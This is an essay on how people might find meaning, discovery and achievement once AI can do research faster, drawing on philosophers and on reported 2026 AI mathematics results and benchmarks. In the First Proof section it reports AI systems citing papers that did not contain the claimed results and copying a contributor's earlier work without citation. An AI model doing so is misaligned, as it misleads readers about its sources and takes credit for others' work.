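Alexander doubts that artificial purposes would survive the technology that made them necessary. Success in weightlifting depends on a person's biology and training, and the sport stays exciting because nobody fully understands either. If a computer could predict exactly what each competitor would lift in two years, the winner would be whoever had nearly perfect genes and never missed a training session. Team games might fare better because chance plays a larger part, but if people had robot bodies, the richest could buy the best ones.

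He also finds some of Bostrom's attempts to restore real usefulness gimmicky. For example, one person might promise to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a difference. This seems gimmicky because the first person makes the promise only to give the climber a purpose. Grandparents who look forward to a child's recital depend on the child in the same way, but nobody had to invent that dependence. Alexander suggests a sporting contest that a whole community cares about as a more natural case.

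Alexander's favorite idea in Bostrom's book, which gets only a few passing mentions, is to create zones where the machines won't intervene, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really can die. Alexander asks what should happen if the dying climber begs for rescue, and he takes such disputes as a sign that politics could remain a source of meaning. He also points out that most people today aren't transforming society or pursuing a great mission, so they would lose less than it might seem if nobody could do those things.

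Writing on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson rejects the premise of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*. He thinks it unlikely that creatures like present-day humans would stay rich, peaceful and in control of a world full of far more capable beings. He also expects values to change a great deal, and complains that Bostrom writes for people much like himself and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. This is a serious objection to the book as a picture of the future. It is a much weaker objection to using the book to sort reasons, provided each person starts from their own list, since someone who wants a large family will give different answers from an Oxford philosopher.

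Bayesian Investor's review *Deep Utopia* (2024) raises nearly the opposite complaint. Bostrom mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, though the reviewer thinks this is a stronger argument than his main ones. If a person can live well without feeling that their efforts serve some end, deep redundancy takes away much less. A student who has wanted to cure people since she was twelve probably can't adopt that attitude at will.

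### Would people find new purposes?

The heads of two AI companies think people will adapt. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting and its rituals, and might have seen no purpose in modern society. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs.

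The comparison shows that people are bad at guessing what later generations will find worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence that people can manage without being needed. Nurses, electricians and accountants do work that a hunter-gatherer could not have imagined, but other people depend on it. So far, when machines have removed one need, others have appeared. History contains no example of a society in which nobody needed anyone's work, and even the landed gentry whom Balwit discusses had servants and tenants who needed them for wages or land.

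Amodei also argues that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to trouble them. He might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and it hardly matters to him that someone elsewhere is much faster. He expects people will still be able to devote years to very difficult tasks, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships anyway.

This is convincing for the cyclist and the pianist, but less so for the cancer student, because an average doctor today still matters to patients whom the best doctor has no time to see. Amodei acknowledges that people can now contribute through *comparative advantage*, which means that even if another person does every task better, someone can be worth employing because they give up less of other output to do a task. A machine available to everyone on request could end that, and he expects AI eventually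 to become cheap and effective enough to do so. He finds the question of how people would then earn a living harder than the question of meaning, and says he discusses both only briefly because he lacks clear answers.

Even if later generations do find purposes, that may not help somebody whose purpose disappears at 40. Many desires, such as the desire to eat well or avoid toothache, matter to people only if they are going to go on living. The philosopher Bernard Williams called a desire *categorical* if it gives a person a reason to go on living, as the desire to finish a novel or see a daughter grow up can. He called a project that gives someone such a reason a *ground project*, and it need not be selfish.

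If the student's ground project is to see doctors catch cancer early, a machine could achieve it in an afternoon. That would be wonderful for patients, but it could leave the student without the desire that had kept them going. Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* that an endless life would become tedious because a person would eventually run out of such desires. A machine that satisfied them on request could bring someone to that point much sooner, at least if they had only one or two.

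However, Williams didn't think most people need a great mission. In a passage that Stafforini's *Category Archives* reproduces, he wrote that the concerns that propel someone "may be of a relatively everyday kind". He added that one good sign that a life has a point is that the person never asks what the point is. A student who also has a marriage, a choir and a garden would be disappointed if AI overtook the thesis, but would still have plenty to live for.

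### If nobody is left to benefit

In his 2012 lectures *The Afterlife*, which became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler examined how much of what people do depends on the assumption that humanity will continue. Extinction would defeat the student's aim, whereas a machine that finds the algorithm first achieves that aim without the student.

In Scheffler's *doomsday scenario*, a person will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Scheffler thinks most people would be profoundly dismayed and would lose interest in many projects. His leading example is cancer research, because success may be a long way off and most of its value lies in benefits to large numbers of people over a long time. Much other science and a good deal of political activism have at least one of these features. He is less sure about the effect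 on art and scholarship, because those projects would keep an audience for a while.

The dismay might simply be grief for loved ones who would die in the collision. To rule that out, Scheffler borrows an *infertility scenario* from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Everyone alive can live out a full life, but no one will follow them. He expects apathy and despair there too, even if robots could look after the last people in old age. The absence of future generations must be what would upset people in this case, since they accept calmly that everyone now alive will die.

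Scheffler admits that these are conjectures about imagined reactions. He also separates the claim that people would stop valuing their activities from the claim that they would be right to stop. If a drug could make them believe, falsely, that humanity would go on, few would think that taking it made cancer research worthwhile again. This suggests that people think the value of such work depends on humanity actually having a future, though they could be mistaken about that for some activities. Scheffler finds it implausible that they would be mistaken about cancer research, but is less certain about intellectual work.

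If humanity were about to end, relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and friendship would probably keep much of its importance. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square already has no point outside the game, so the end of humanity can't make it more pointless. Still, Scheffler suspects that people enjoy games partly as a rest from things that really matter, so games might lose their appeal if little else mattered. This is also a problem for Bostrom's artificial purposes, since his utopians would have few practical burdens to rest from.

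The philosopher Susan Wolf disputes Scheffler's view of how people should react. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Death and the Afterlife*, she agrees that the news would be disorienting at first but sees no good reason for people not to "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman describes Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and no one will photograph it or discuss it afterwards. If Alice learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, the guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value it less. This seems right, though an artist who also hoped to keep a tradition alive would have lost something.

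Mark Johnston, writing in Boston Review about *Death and the Afterlife*, extends Scheffler's reasoning to futures in which people survive. He would find it just as demoralizing as extinction if humanity lasted but people did nothing except take part in reality shows. A novelist who expects AI to leave people alive but passive might feel the same. But if a life has value only if valuable lives come after it, then the last generation's lives have none, and neither do the lives of the generation before, all the way back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme and concludes that the condition must be false. Conversation, music and raising children bring joy that doesn't need to be justified by what happens later.

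Johnston's argument preserves many reasons for doing things, but not the reason that depends on future patients. For that, Timmerman recommends looking at whom a project is for. He thinks most people's projects are mainly for those already alive, and that people who lost a future-oriented project could often make up for it with an equally meaningful one that helps the living. Switching projects is easier for someone choosing a thesis topic than for a researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure.

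An AI catastrophe would differ from Scheffler's cases because it is uncertain and would probably cut the researcher's own life short. Its date would still matter when choosing a research topic. If humanity ended in 2060, a diagnostic algorithm that hospitals installed in 2033 would have helped patients for 27 years, while basic research that needed until 2070 to produce a cure would have helped none.

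## Discovery and achievement when a machine could get there first

If a machine finds the student's result tomorrow, most reasons for doing the doctorate still hold at least in part, but the student can no longer be first. Lederman grew up in a house where scientists were heroes and discoveries were the "grand prizes of life". In his essay, first published in 2025, he asks whether humanity would suffer an irreparable loss if machines made all the discoveries. He concludes that it wouldn't, although he expects to grieve.

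### The argument from scarce discoveries

Lederman's model is polar exploration. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds. Robert Falcon Scott, whose motorized sleds had failed him, arrived on foot a month later and was devastated to see Amundsen's flag. He had come "without the reward of priority", he wrote, and he died on the return journey. In 1926 Amundsen flew over the North Pole in an airship, and skis and dogsleds already belonged to the past. Lederman thinks the exploration of ideas may be entering a similar twilight. The argument for dreading it runs like this:

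1. Making a worthwhile discovery is good in itself for the person who makes it, apart from anything it leads to.
2. Each discovery can happen for the first time only once.
3. Worthwhile discoveries are scarce enough that machines could make nearly all of those within human reach.
4. If machines did so, people would permanently lose one of the ways in which a life can go well.

Discoveries seem less scarce in mathematics than at the Pole, because there is no last theorem and most new results raise further questions. But machines could answer every question worth asking before a person does, even if the questions never run out. People might still be first to answer questions too obscure for anyone to give to a machine. Alex Fischer, a physicist who commented on Lederman's essay, would consider exploring deep caves full time if AI made people ineffective at physics, because people still chart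 caves in person. Fischer admits that better robots would rule that out too.

Scott lost the race to the South Pole to another person, whereas if a machine makes a discovery first, no person wins. That difference matters a great deal to humanity but hardly at all to the runner-up, for whom AI is one more rival, if an extremely fast one. If other laboratories have a 30% chance of reaching the thesis result before the student, the student has a 70% chance of being first without AI. Including the earlier guess of an 80% risk from AI, and treating the two risks as independent, lowers that chance to 14%. A student who cares most about being first should probably find another topic.

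### Fleming and the alien

Lederman eventually rejects the premise that discovery is good in itself. Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin saved thousands of lives, perhaps millions. If historians of the far future learned that an alien had discovered it thousands of years before him, Lederman thinks nobody would judge Fleming's life worse for that, because Fleming relieved enormous suffering on earth and the alien did not. He concludes that a discovery matters because of the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself and the practical problem it solves.

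The example is persuasive partly because it changes so little about Fleming's situation. He never hears of the alien, he is still the first human to find the drug, and patients still depend on him for it. If he had learned about the alien in 1950, he might have been disappointed, but the patients he had helped would have been just as healthy. If the alien's notes had instead reached London in 1927, the year before Fleming noticed his mould, doctors could have made penicillin from them, and his own work would have saved nobody. The important thing missing from his life would then be the good he did, rather than his place in the order of discoverers.

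AI is much more like the notes that arrive in 1927. A company whose system finds the cancer algorithm first will probably publish or sell it, so the student loses both priority and usefulness. Even if Lederman is right that priority is worth little, his example can't reassure this student, whose work would also lose the consequences that he says matter.

A near tie is a better test of priority alone. Two laboratories find the same drug independently, and one announces it on Monday and the other on Thursday. Patients get the drug either way. The Thursday team may lose a prize and some job offers, since scientific careers reward priority, but its members worked as well and understood as much. This supports Lederman, because it implies that any value being first has of its own must be small.

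Some people still care about being first. A mountaineer who had climbed Everest told Lederman that climbers disagree about many things but generally think it very special to do something first. Scott had organized an expedition around it. The alien doesn't frustrate any of Fleming's aims, because people want to be first within some group, not in the history of the universe. A person could still be the first human to climb a mountain on Mars or to understand why a certain tumour shows up as it does. Lederman agrees that people might celebrate the first humans on Mars even if AI had done most of the work, but he suspects that an easy trip would impress nobody.

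In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan similarly thinks that nearly all the value of being the best at Go lies in the quality of the play rather than the ranking. If the universe contained only five Go players, all untalented, one of them would be the greatest of all time, but this would be worth very little. Being first also has little value in itself, since anybody can be the first to count the tiles in a particular station.

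It may also become harder to know who was first. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a researcher, Spielman, who says it used to make sense to credit whoever published first because nobody could easily steal an idea without breaking into an office or a computer. Now many researchers work with AI systems that might be training on their data, and a system could suggest one person's half-finished work to another. If that happens often, a student could publish first, in good faith, without knowing that someone else had the idea earlier. Being first would then be a poor goal for a five-year project, because nobody could reliably tell who had achieved it.

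### Service, and grief at its end

If discoveries matter because of the good they do, people have more to fear from machines doing all the good than from machines making the discoveries first. Lederman uses *service* to mean work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, and he thinks service, unlike discovery, is clearly good in itself. He finds this idea in *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the modern use of the word "robot". A factory manager promises that robots will free everybody from "the degradation of labor", and the company's engineer answers that "there was something good in service".

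Lederman therefore accepts that people would lose something valuable if nobody needed their work, but he denies that the loss would outweigh the gains. One of his reasons is that much existing work is bad. Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan, searched for a job that would leave him time for himself, failed to find one, and cycled to Tibet and back. His 2021 post "Lying Flat is Justice" went viral among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also sees a kind of narcissism in mourning the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. A doctor who hoped a disease would continue, so as to have more patients to cure, would have forgotten why curing them is good.

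The young Karl Marx anticipated the pessimists in notes from 1844, which describe people as realizing their nature by producing things that meet one another's needs. Lederman asked the philosopher Brian Leiter about this reading. In Leiter Reports' *On dreading the AI future* (2025), Leiter objected that Marx's lasting ideal was spontaneous activity, in which people make things because they want to. Such work needn't meet a material need, so AI could end necessary labour without harming it, and the urgent question would be who controls the machines. Lederman replied with a passage from Marx's notes on James Mill, in which the producer enjoys knowing that the product has satisfied someone's need. Leiter accepted that the passage contains this view, but thought it implausible and said it played no significant role in Marx's later work.

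Lederman looks at smaller, similar losses to understand how it would feel to lose work that is needed. In 1873 William Shanks, a British mathematician, published π to 707 digits, calculated by hand. He made a mistake at digit 527, so almost 200 of the digits were wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000, calculating in the mornings and checking in the afternoons. Sixty years after his death, a machine could have produced the table in a day. Lederman feels sad about Shanks but doesn't grieve over the end of calculation by hand.

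Shanks is a disturbing example for anyone about to start a long project, but he finished his table decades before the machine existed. Anyone who wanted the table in the meantime had to use his. It was useful until something replaced it, as Isola's good diagnosis was in the years before a cure. It is sad that a machine could do in a day what took Shanks so many mornings, but that comparison became possible only afterwards, and it doesn't change how useful the table had already been.

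Lederman thinks the grief he expects more closely resembles that of old people in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live. Its dialects have separate words for chestnuts that are boiled, dried or ground into porridge, and names for each short stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people no longer speak these dialects. The old people miss that life but don't want to return to it, because they couldn't be sure of a meal back then. A person can reasonably grieve for something and still think the world is better on balance without it. So Lederman's dread of automation isn't evidence that an automated world would be worse.

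Lederman could still be worse off without needed work. He fears that he is too old to adapt and that only a later generation will know how to live well without it. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living*, uses this gap between generations to answer optimists who say that families, hobbies, sport and civic life can supply whatever meaning work supplied. He argues that the sources of meaning open to a person depend on a history and an identity formed over many years, so a better source may exist but be of no use to someone who has just lost the old one. He is writing about the transition, when machines have taken many jobs but most people still work.

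This is compatible with Lederman's conclusion, since humanity can gain even if a generation loses. A 22-year-old student would have less to undo than a late-career researcher.

### What would survive

Lederman thinks people would have love, friendship and machine-made art better than any humans have made. He thinks several other good things would remain too, including understanding. According to a Buddhist text he cites, understanding that everything is impermanent leads a person away from suffering, no matter who understood it first. He suspects that knowing how penicillin works matters mainly for what doctors can do with it, but that understanding mathematics or the nature of human existence may be good in its own right.

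If he's right, the cancer student gets less consolation than a mathematician would, because the mechanics of tumour images look a lot like the mechanics of penicillin. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) offer the student more in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, and argue that people should keep doing science anyway. Anyone can gain knowledge by being told, but to understand something, a person has to grasp for themselves how and why it is so. They think this understanding is valuable in itself in any science.

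Heidari and Mohseni add that a society needs people who understand its scientific findings. People who can't explain a result can't notice when it fails or argue about whether to use it, and they couldn't carry on if the AI became unavailable. So a community must be able to explain its findings, challenge them and train new people to do both. An obvious objection is that more people would die if science were slower and led by humans. Heidari and Mohseni would let hospitals use a treatment that works before anyone knows why, and make explaining it a priority for later research. Doctors used general anaesthesia this way for more than a century. Heidari and Mohseni concede that spending effort on explanation still has a downside.

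These arguments are strong because they don't depend on looking for something AI can't do. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) compares that strategy to a "god of the gaps", because the list of supposedly essential human abilities keeps shrinking. But an argument that a community must understand its science doesn't show that this student must. A few hundred well-trained people might be enough to check what AI finds about tumours. Heidari and Mohseni also accept that human checks would matter less if people could verify that AI was reliable and shared their aims. The student would then have to rely mostly on the value of understanding for its own sake and on people's right to decide together what science is for.

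Lederman also expects people to pursue *artificial projects*, his name for Suits's games, which are close to Bostrom's artificial purposes. Skiers, for example, already fly to Antarctica to ski only the last degree of latitude to the Pole. The last item on his list is self-fashioning, which means forming one's own character, including patience, humour and tastes. He says no machine can do this for anyone. One reader, Jason Polak, objected that people become who they are partly by facing real objectives. Lederman answered that he climbs rocks rather badly and reads novels he could never write, and that both are part of who he is. That seems right, but he became that person while also having a job that mattered to him.

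None of this consoles him much, because he trained to produce knowledge, and acquiring what machines have already found isn't the same. He also fears losing the feeling of being part of a joint effort. He has it now because he can follow enough of the best work in science and art, though he calls his own field a backwater. He would lose it if machines' work became as alien to people as human work is to a cockroach. This could affect far more people than losing the chance to be first, since most researchers never make a famous discovery but many can follow one.

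### The achievement gap

A discovery is only one kind of achievement. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, ask what automation does to achievements in paid work generally, and they judge an achievement by four factors:

- how valuable the output is;
- whether the person made a significant contribution that wasn't just luck;
- how much effort, time, attention or stress the person committed to it;
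- whether the person acted voluntarily.

No single factor determines what counts as an achievement. Mozart may have composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would need, but the opera is no less an achievement. Someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something. Luck undermines an achievement more than ease or coercion does. A lottery winner caused the win by buying a ticket but, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *the intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) explains, didn't bring it about through skill.

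An *achievement gap* opens when machines take over the part of the work that earned the credit. Danaher and Nyholm think voluntariness hardly changes, but the other factors can. The table applies their analysis to the doctorate.

| What AI does | Value of the student's own output | The student's contribution | Cost to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out the student's plans | Mostly stays high | Large, unless the AI uses methods nobody can explain | Falls |
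| Does the research while the student keeps the system running | Falls | Indirect | Varies |
| Plans the research and tells the student which scans to collect | Falls | Limited to carrying out the plan | Planning disappears, legwork remains |
| Does everything | None left | None left | None left |

Danaher and Nyholm compare people who maintain the machines to a touring musician's road crew. The concert couldn't happen without the crew, but the audience came for the music. Danaher and Nyholm worry most about people who follow a machine's orders, such as warehouse workers who walk a route an algorithm planned. A worker may be exhausted from running all day, but the extra effort doesn't make up for losing the chance to plan or invent anything.

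None of the four factors depends on whether a machine could have done the same work. If the student designs the algorithm and hospitals use it, the achievement is complete by this standard, even if an AI could have designed it in an afternoon but nobody asked it to. The achievement is diminished only when a machine actually does the work, which is some comfort to people in neglected fields.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, points out that the thesis could mean either that automation opens some achievement gaps or that it leaves people with fewer chances to achieve things at work overall. Only the second would be a serious threat, and to establish it Danaher and Nyholm would have to show that automation removes more opportunities for achievement than it creates. A student who no longer has to write image-processing code, for example, might attempt a harder medical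 question than any doctoral student could have managed in 2020. Scripter thinks the better complaint for workers who take orders from an algorithm is that they have lost their autonomy.

That reply works as long as people can move on to something harder. Karlan makes the same point about AI tutors and tools, which raise the level people can reach. He is much more worried about displacement, where machines make all the important discoveries in a field and people only look after the machines. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Working out protein structures used to take great skill, and that skill could still be worth having, but universities paid people to use it because biology needed the answers. Without that need, it becomes a game that somebody else has to fund. The pianist can carry on at home after work, but the cancer student needs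 patients' scans, which hospitals don't give to hobbyists.

### When there is an easy way

Danaher and Nyholm built their account partly on the work of the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who puts less weight on the result than they do. In *Achievement*, a summary of her book, Bradford (2016) defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. The product can be worthless in itself, like crossing a finish line. Because the process must be difficult, tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people. An achievement can involve luck if the person also deserves credit, and her example, like Lederman's, is penicillin.

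Bradford explains why difficulty is valuable even though people usually try to avoid it. The explanation relies on perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. Difficult activities exercise the will, and competence exercises reason. Neither requires being first, so a student who solved a problem alone in 2032, unaware that a machine had solved it in 2030, would have achieved just as much as if the machine had not.

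Philosophers disagree about whether the machine would also have achieved something. Kieval, in *Artificial achievements*, argues that the Go program AlphaGo met Bradford's conditions when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Karlan doubts it, because playing Go isn't difficult for the program in any obvious sense and it probably lacks the beliefs that competence requires. The answer makes little difference to the student. Karlan also says that if aliens turned up who could reason and exercise their wills just as people do, people would have no less reason to develop those capacities.

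An easy machine route needn't make the hard route any easier. Bradford also uses the example of taking a helicopter up Everest, which would hardly be an achievement, though climbing it remains one. Similarly, finding the cause of an algorithm's errors by thinking remains difficult even when a machine could find it in a minute. It stops being difficult only for someone who asks the machine, and that person may also lack competence. According to Karlan, Bradford holds that competence requires enough justified true beliefs about what one is doing. A student who submits code they can't explain doesn't have them.

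One problem for the account is how much credit to give for difficulty. Karlan borrows a case from the philosopher Sukaina Hirji, in which a brother and sister in Elizabethan England have equal gifts for poetry. He has time and encouragement and writes great poems, while she writes weaker ones between household duties. If difficulty adds value, her struggle should make up for some of the poems' flaws. Hirji objects that the obstacles deprived her of achievement. Working on a thesis for five years when AI could supply the finished answer immediately might also take more willpower than working without that option, but it would be strange if the thesis became a greater achievement each time somebody released a better model.

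Bradford considers the objection that such effort is arbitrary. On her account, washing all one's clothes with a basin and washboard would be an achievement because it is very difficult, yet nobody seems to have a reason to do it. She replies that people do things like this all the time, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily buy better, and that what they choose in their leisure shows what they find worth doing for its own sake. The reason to use a washboard is outweighed because most people have more valuable achievements to pursue, and obligations to others often come before both. Danaher and Nyholm are stricter, holding that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder and that finding an easier way can be an achievement too.

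Whether it is arbitrary to refuse a machine's help depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants to understand a proof has to work through it themselves, so doing that isn't a self-imposed handicap. But a student who just wants clean data gains nothing by removing duplicate scans by hand. If patients are waiting for the result, refusing a faster method is worse than arbitrary, because it makes them wait longer for the sake of the student's sense of achievement.

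Bradford's account still leaves out part of what a researcher could lose. One reader put a case like the sealed envelope to Lederman: an AI knows the answers to mathematical questions but refuses to reveal them until a human works them out. The work would be as difficult and demand as much competence as ever, but Lederman thought it would be rather like solving a hard sudoku, which seemed to him quite different from research. A student who feels the same wants to add knowledge that nobody yet has, and even a very hard puzzle with a hidden answer wouldn't let them do that.

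## What happened to mathematicians in 2026

The short-window argument says that people should achieve what they can before AI makes human work unnecessary. In most professions, nobody can yet check whether that is good advice. In mathematics, AI solved several of the most famous open problems within about four months in 2026, and mathematicians had to decide how to respond. Their field was unusually exposed because it requires no laboratories or patient scans, so there was little to slow AI down once it could find proofs. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, adds that companies had commercial reasons to start with mathematics, since hard mathematics impresses the public and companies lose no profit by giving theorems away.

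### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

On 19 July, during the World Cup final, Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 worked on the Jacobian conjecture. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, then announced on social media that the conjecture was false. The conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of coordinates into another using only addition and multiplication. Mathematicians had believed that if such a rule is reversible near every point, it must be reversible as a whole. Claude found a rule for which this fails, with a formula short enough to fit in a tweet. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, Alpöge put it to the model, and several other mathematicians confirmed the answer. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*,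 writes that a few months earlier a result like this could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job.

The Navier–Stokes proof, which Jiang Yifan compared with months of work on one article, followed on 8 September. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Sergiu Klainerman reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that OpenAI's effort used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. This line of attack also drew on human ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Alpöge and AI tools, credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind their programme. He also describes pressure to release results before he and Alpöge could turn the generated proofs into readable arguments. Mathematicians still disagree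 about who deserves the credit.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts at once, in many areas of mathematics. Mathematicians had spent decades posing the questions and developing the methods in those areas, but Klainerman complains that the manuscripts contained little explanation of how they built on earlier work or what their new ideas were. Mathematicians also had to check them. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said the release had "annihilated" his field of research.

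On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had still described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Alpöge says he guided Claude's search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

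He published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that other mathematicians usually take months to check a claim of this size. The organizations behind Lean confirmed this one the next day. They made sure that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, that nobody had quietly changed a definition, and that the proof didn't exploit a fault in the software. Other mathematicians also ran the code themselves.

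These accounts of who did what come largely from people who work for the AI companies or are in dispute with them, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the human share of the work clearly varied a lot. For the Jacobian conjecture, the known human contribution to the discovery was little more than choosing the problem and running the model. Alpöge, by contrast, seems to have guided the Riemann proof much as a supervisor guides a very strong student.

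### What the First Proof tests found

Famous successes are poor evidence of what AI can do with an ordinary research problem, because companies announce what worked. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that nobody had made progress on for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving.

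The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, was set up to avoid this. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The contributors had solved each problem in at most eight pages but had never put the solutions online. The organizers discarded some candidates and confirmed that several leading models failed on the remaining ten in short trials. Then they ran four AI systems themselves: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that repeatedly call publicly available models. Each system had up to 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one.

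Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning one the organizers rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this score combines the results of four systems. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One solution used a new approach that impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

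ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost between $8 and $16 per problem, and the academic systems cost between $36 and $951. The contributor of one problem expected a strong third- or fourth-year doctoral student to need two or three weeks to prove the result and write it up. Each of the four systems cost between $8 and $673 to run on that problem.

The referees complained that the systems tended to explain routine steps in detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Three systems solved a problem by adapting the contributor's own earlier paper, in places line by line, and some of them never cited it. A journal would have treated that as plagiarism if a person had done it.

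In October the project released a third batch. *ProofCouncil*, one of the academic systems from the June test, solved nine of the ten new problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems and the scoring had changed, so comparing the two batches doesn't give an exact rate of improvement. But a student would be unwise to count on AI still failing to solve the three problems that no system solved in June.

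*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, each interesting enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. The models might have solved more with a larger budget, as the millions spent on Navier–Stokes suggest.

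A typical thesis problem probably lies between these tests. A supervisor tends to pick a question that looks solvable within a few years by known methods, which makes it more like First Proof's problems than like most of the Erdős conjectures. Anyone else who thought to give the same question to an AI could probably do so for less than the price of a laptop.

### Did hurrying help?

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Geordie Williamson (2026) recalls preparing his lecture for the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's largest meeting. In early May he thought he would need several slides to convince mathematicians that AI chatbots could sometimes be useful in research. About eleven weeks later, the Jacobian conjecture had been settled. A mathematician who waited for visible evidence of AI's abilities before hurrying to finish a project might have had time to complete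 a paper, but not a doctorate.

Ronnie Cheng's experience is the nearest thing to a test case. He finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and before releasing it he gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus, which found an equivalent proof without access to his work. Weinreich calls Cheng's paper typical of most research mathematics. Finishing first, in June, mainly gave Cheng good evidence of his own ability, since readers could still assume that anyone who published such a paper could do the mathematics. From July onwards, a similar paper was much weaker evidence of its author's ability.

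So the short-window argument was right that the time was short. Mathematicians who had just finished a doctorate were luckier than those just starting one, though most of them owed that to the year they were born. In the argument, the window also closes all at once, but in mathematics it has closed unevenly. People were still proving important theorems over the summer, often with AI's help. Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung announced a proof of a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov had proposed 16 years earlier, and acknowledged having "discussed ideas with ChatGPT".

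### Tao's five stages

If AI can find proofs, mathematicians need to explain what else they are trying to achieve. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao (2026) asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do a reasonable share of research-level tasks, and then asks what mathematics is for. Its goals include solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training the next generation and creating works of lasting beauty.

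For a long time, progress towards any one of these goals usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem often required inventing a technique. Other researchers gathered around it, students learned it, and it ended up in textbooks. Universities and prize committees could therefore reward the person who solved the problem and count on the rest to follow. Tao warns that this fails under *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this because AI systems are good at producing what looks satisfactory, and the companies that build them profit from achievements that are easy to quote.

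Anyone who knows some algebra can check the formula in the Jacobian result, for example, but it is much harder to see where the formula came from. The result also arrived without the techniques and the group of trained researchers that a human solution might have produced.

Tao identifies five stages of problem-solving by starting from a simple goal and revising it each time it fails. Solving as many problems as possible produces a lot of wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may be one that nobody understands, so somebody has to explain it. Even a clear explanation achieves little unless other mathematicians absorb the result and use it. In the last stage, which Tao calls *canonicalization*, the important results enter the standard theory, each with its best proof instead of its first one. The table shows what AI can do at each stage.

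| Stage | What has to happen | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A proof exists | Solve famous problems, sometimes with little guidance |
| Verification | Others can be sure it is correct | Write proofs that a computer checks |
| Exposition | Mathematicians can read and follow it | Write fluently, but often obscure the hard steps |
| Acceptance | Other mathematicians digest it and use it | Filter out poor submissions |
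| Canonicalization | It becomes part of the standard theory | Very little yet, and Tao expects this to change least |

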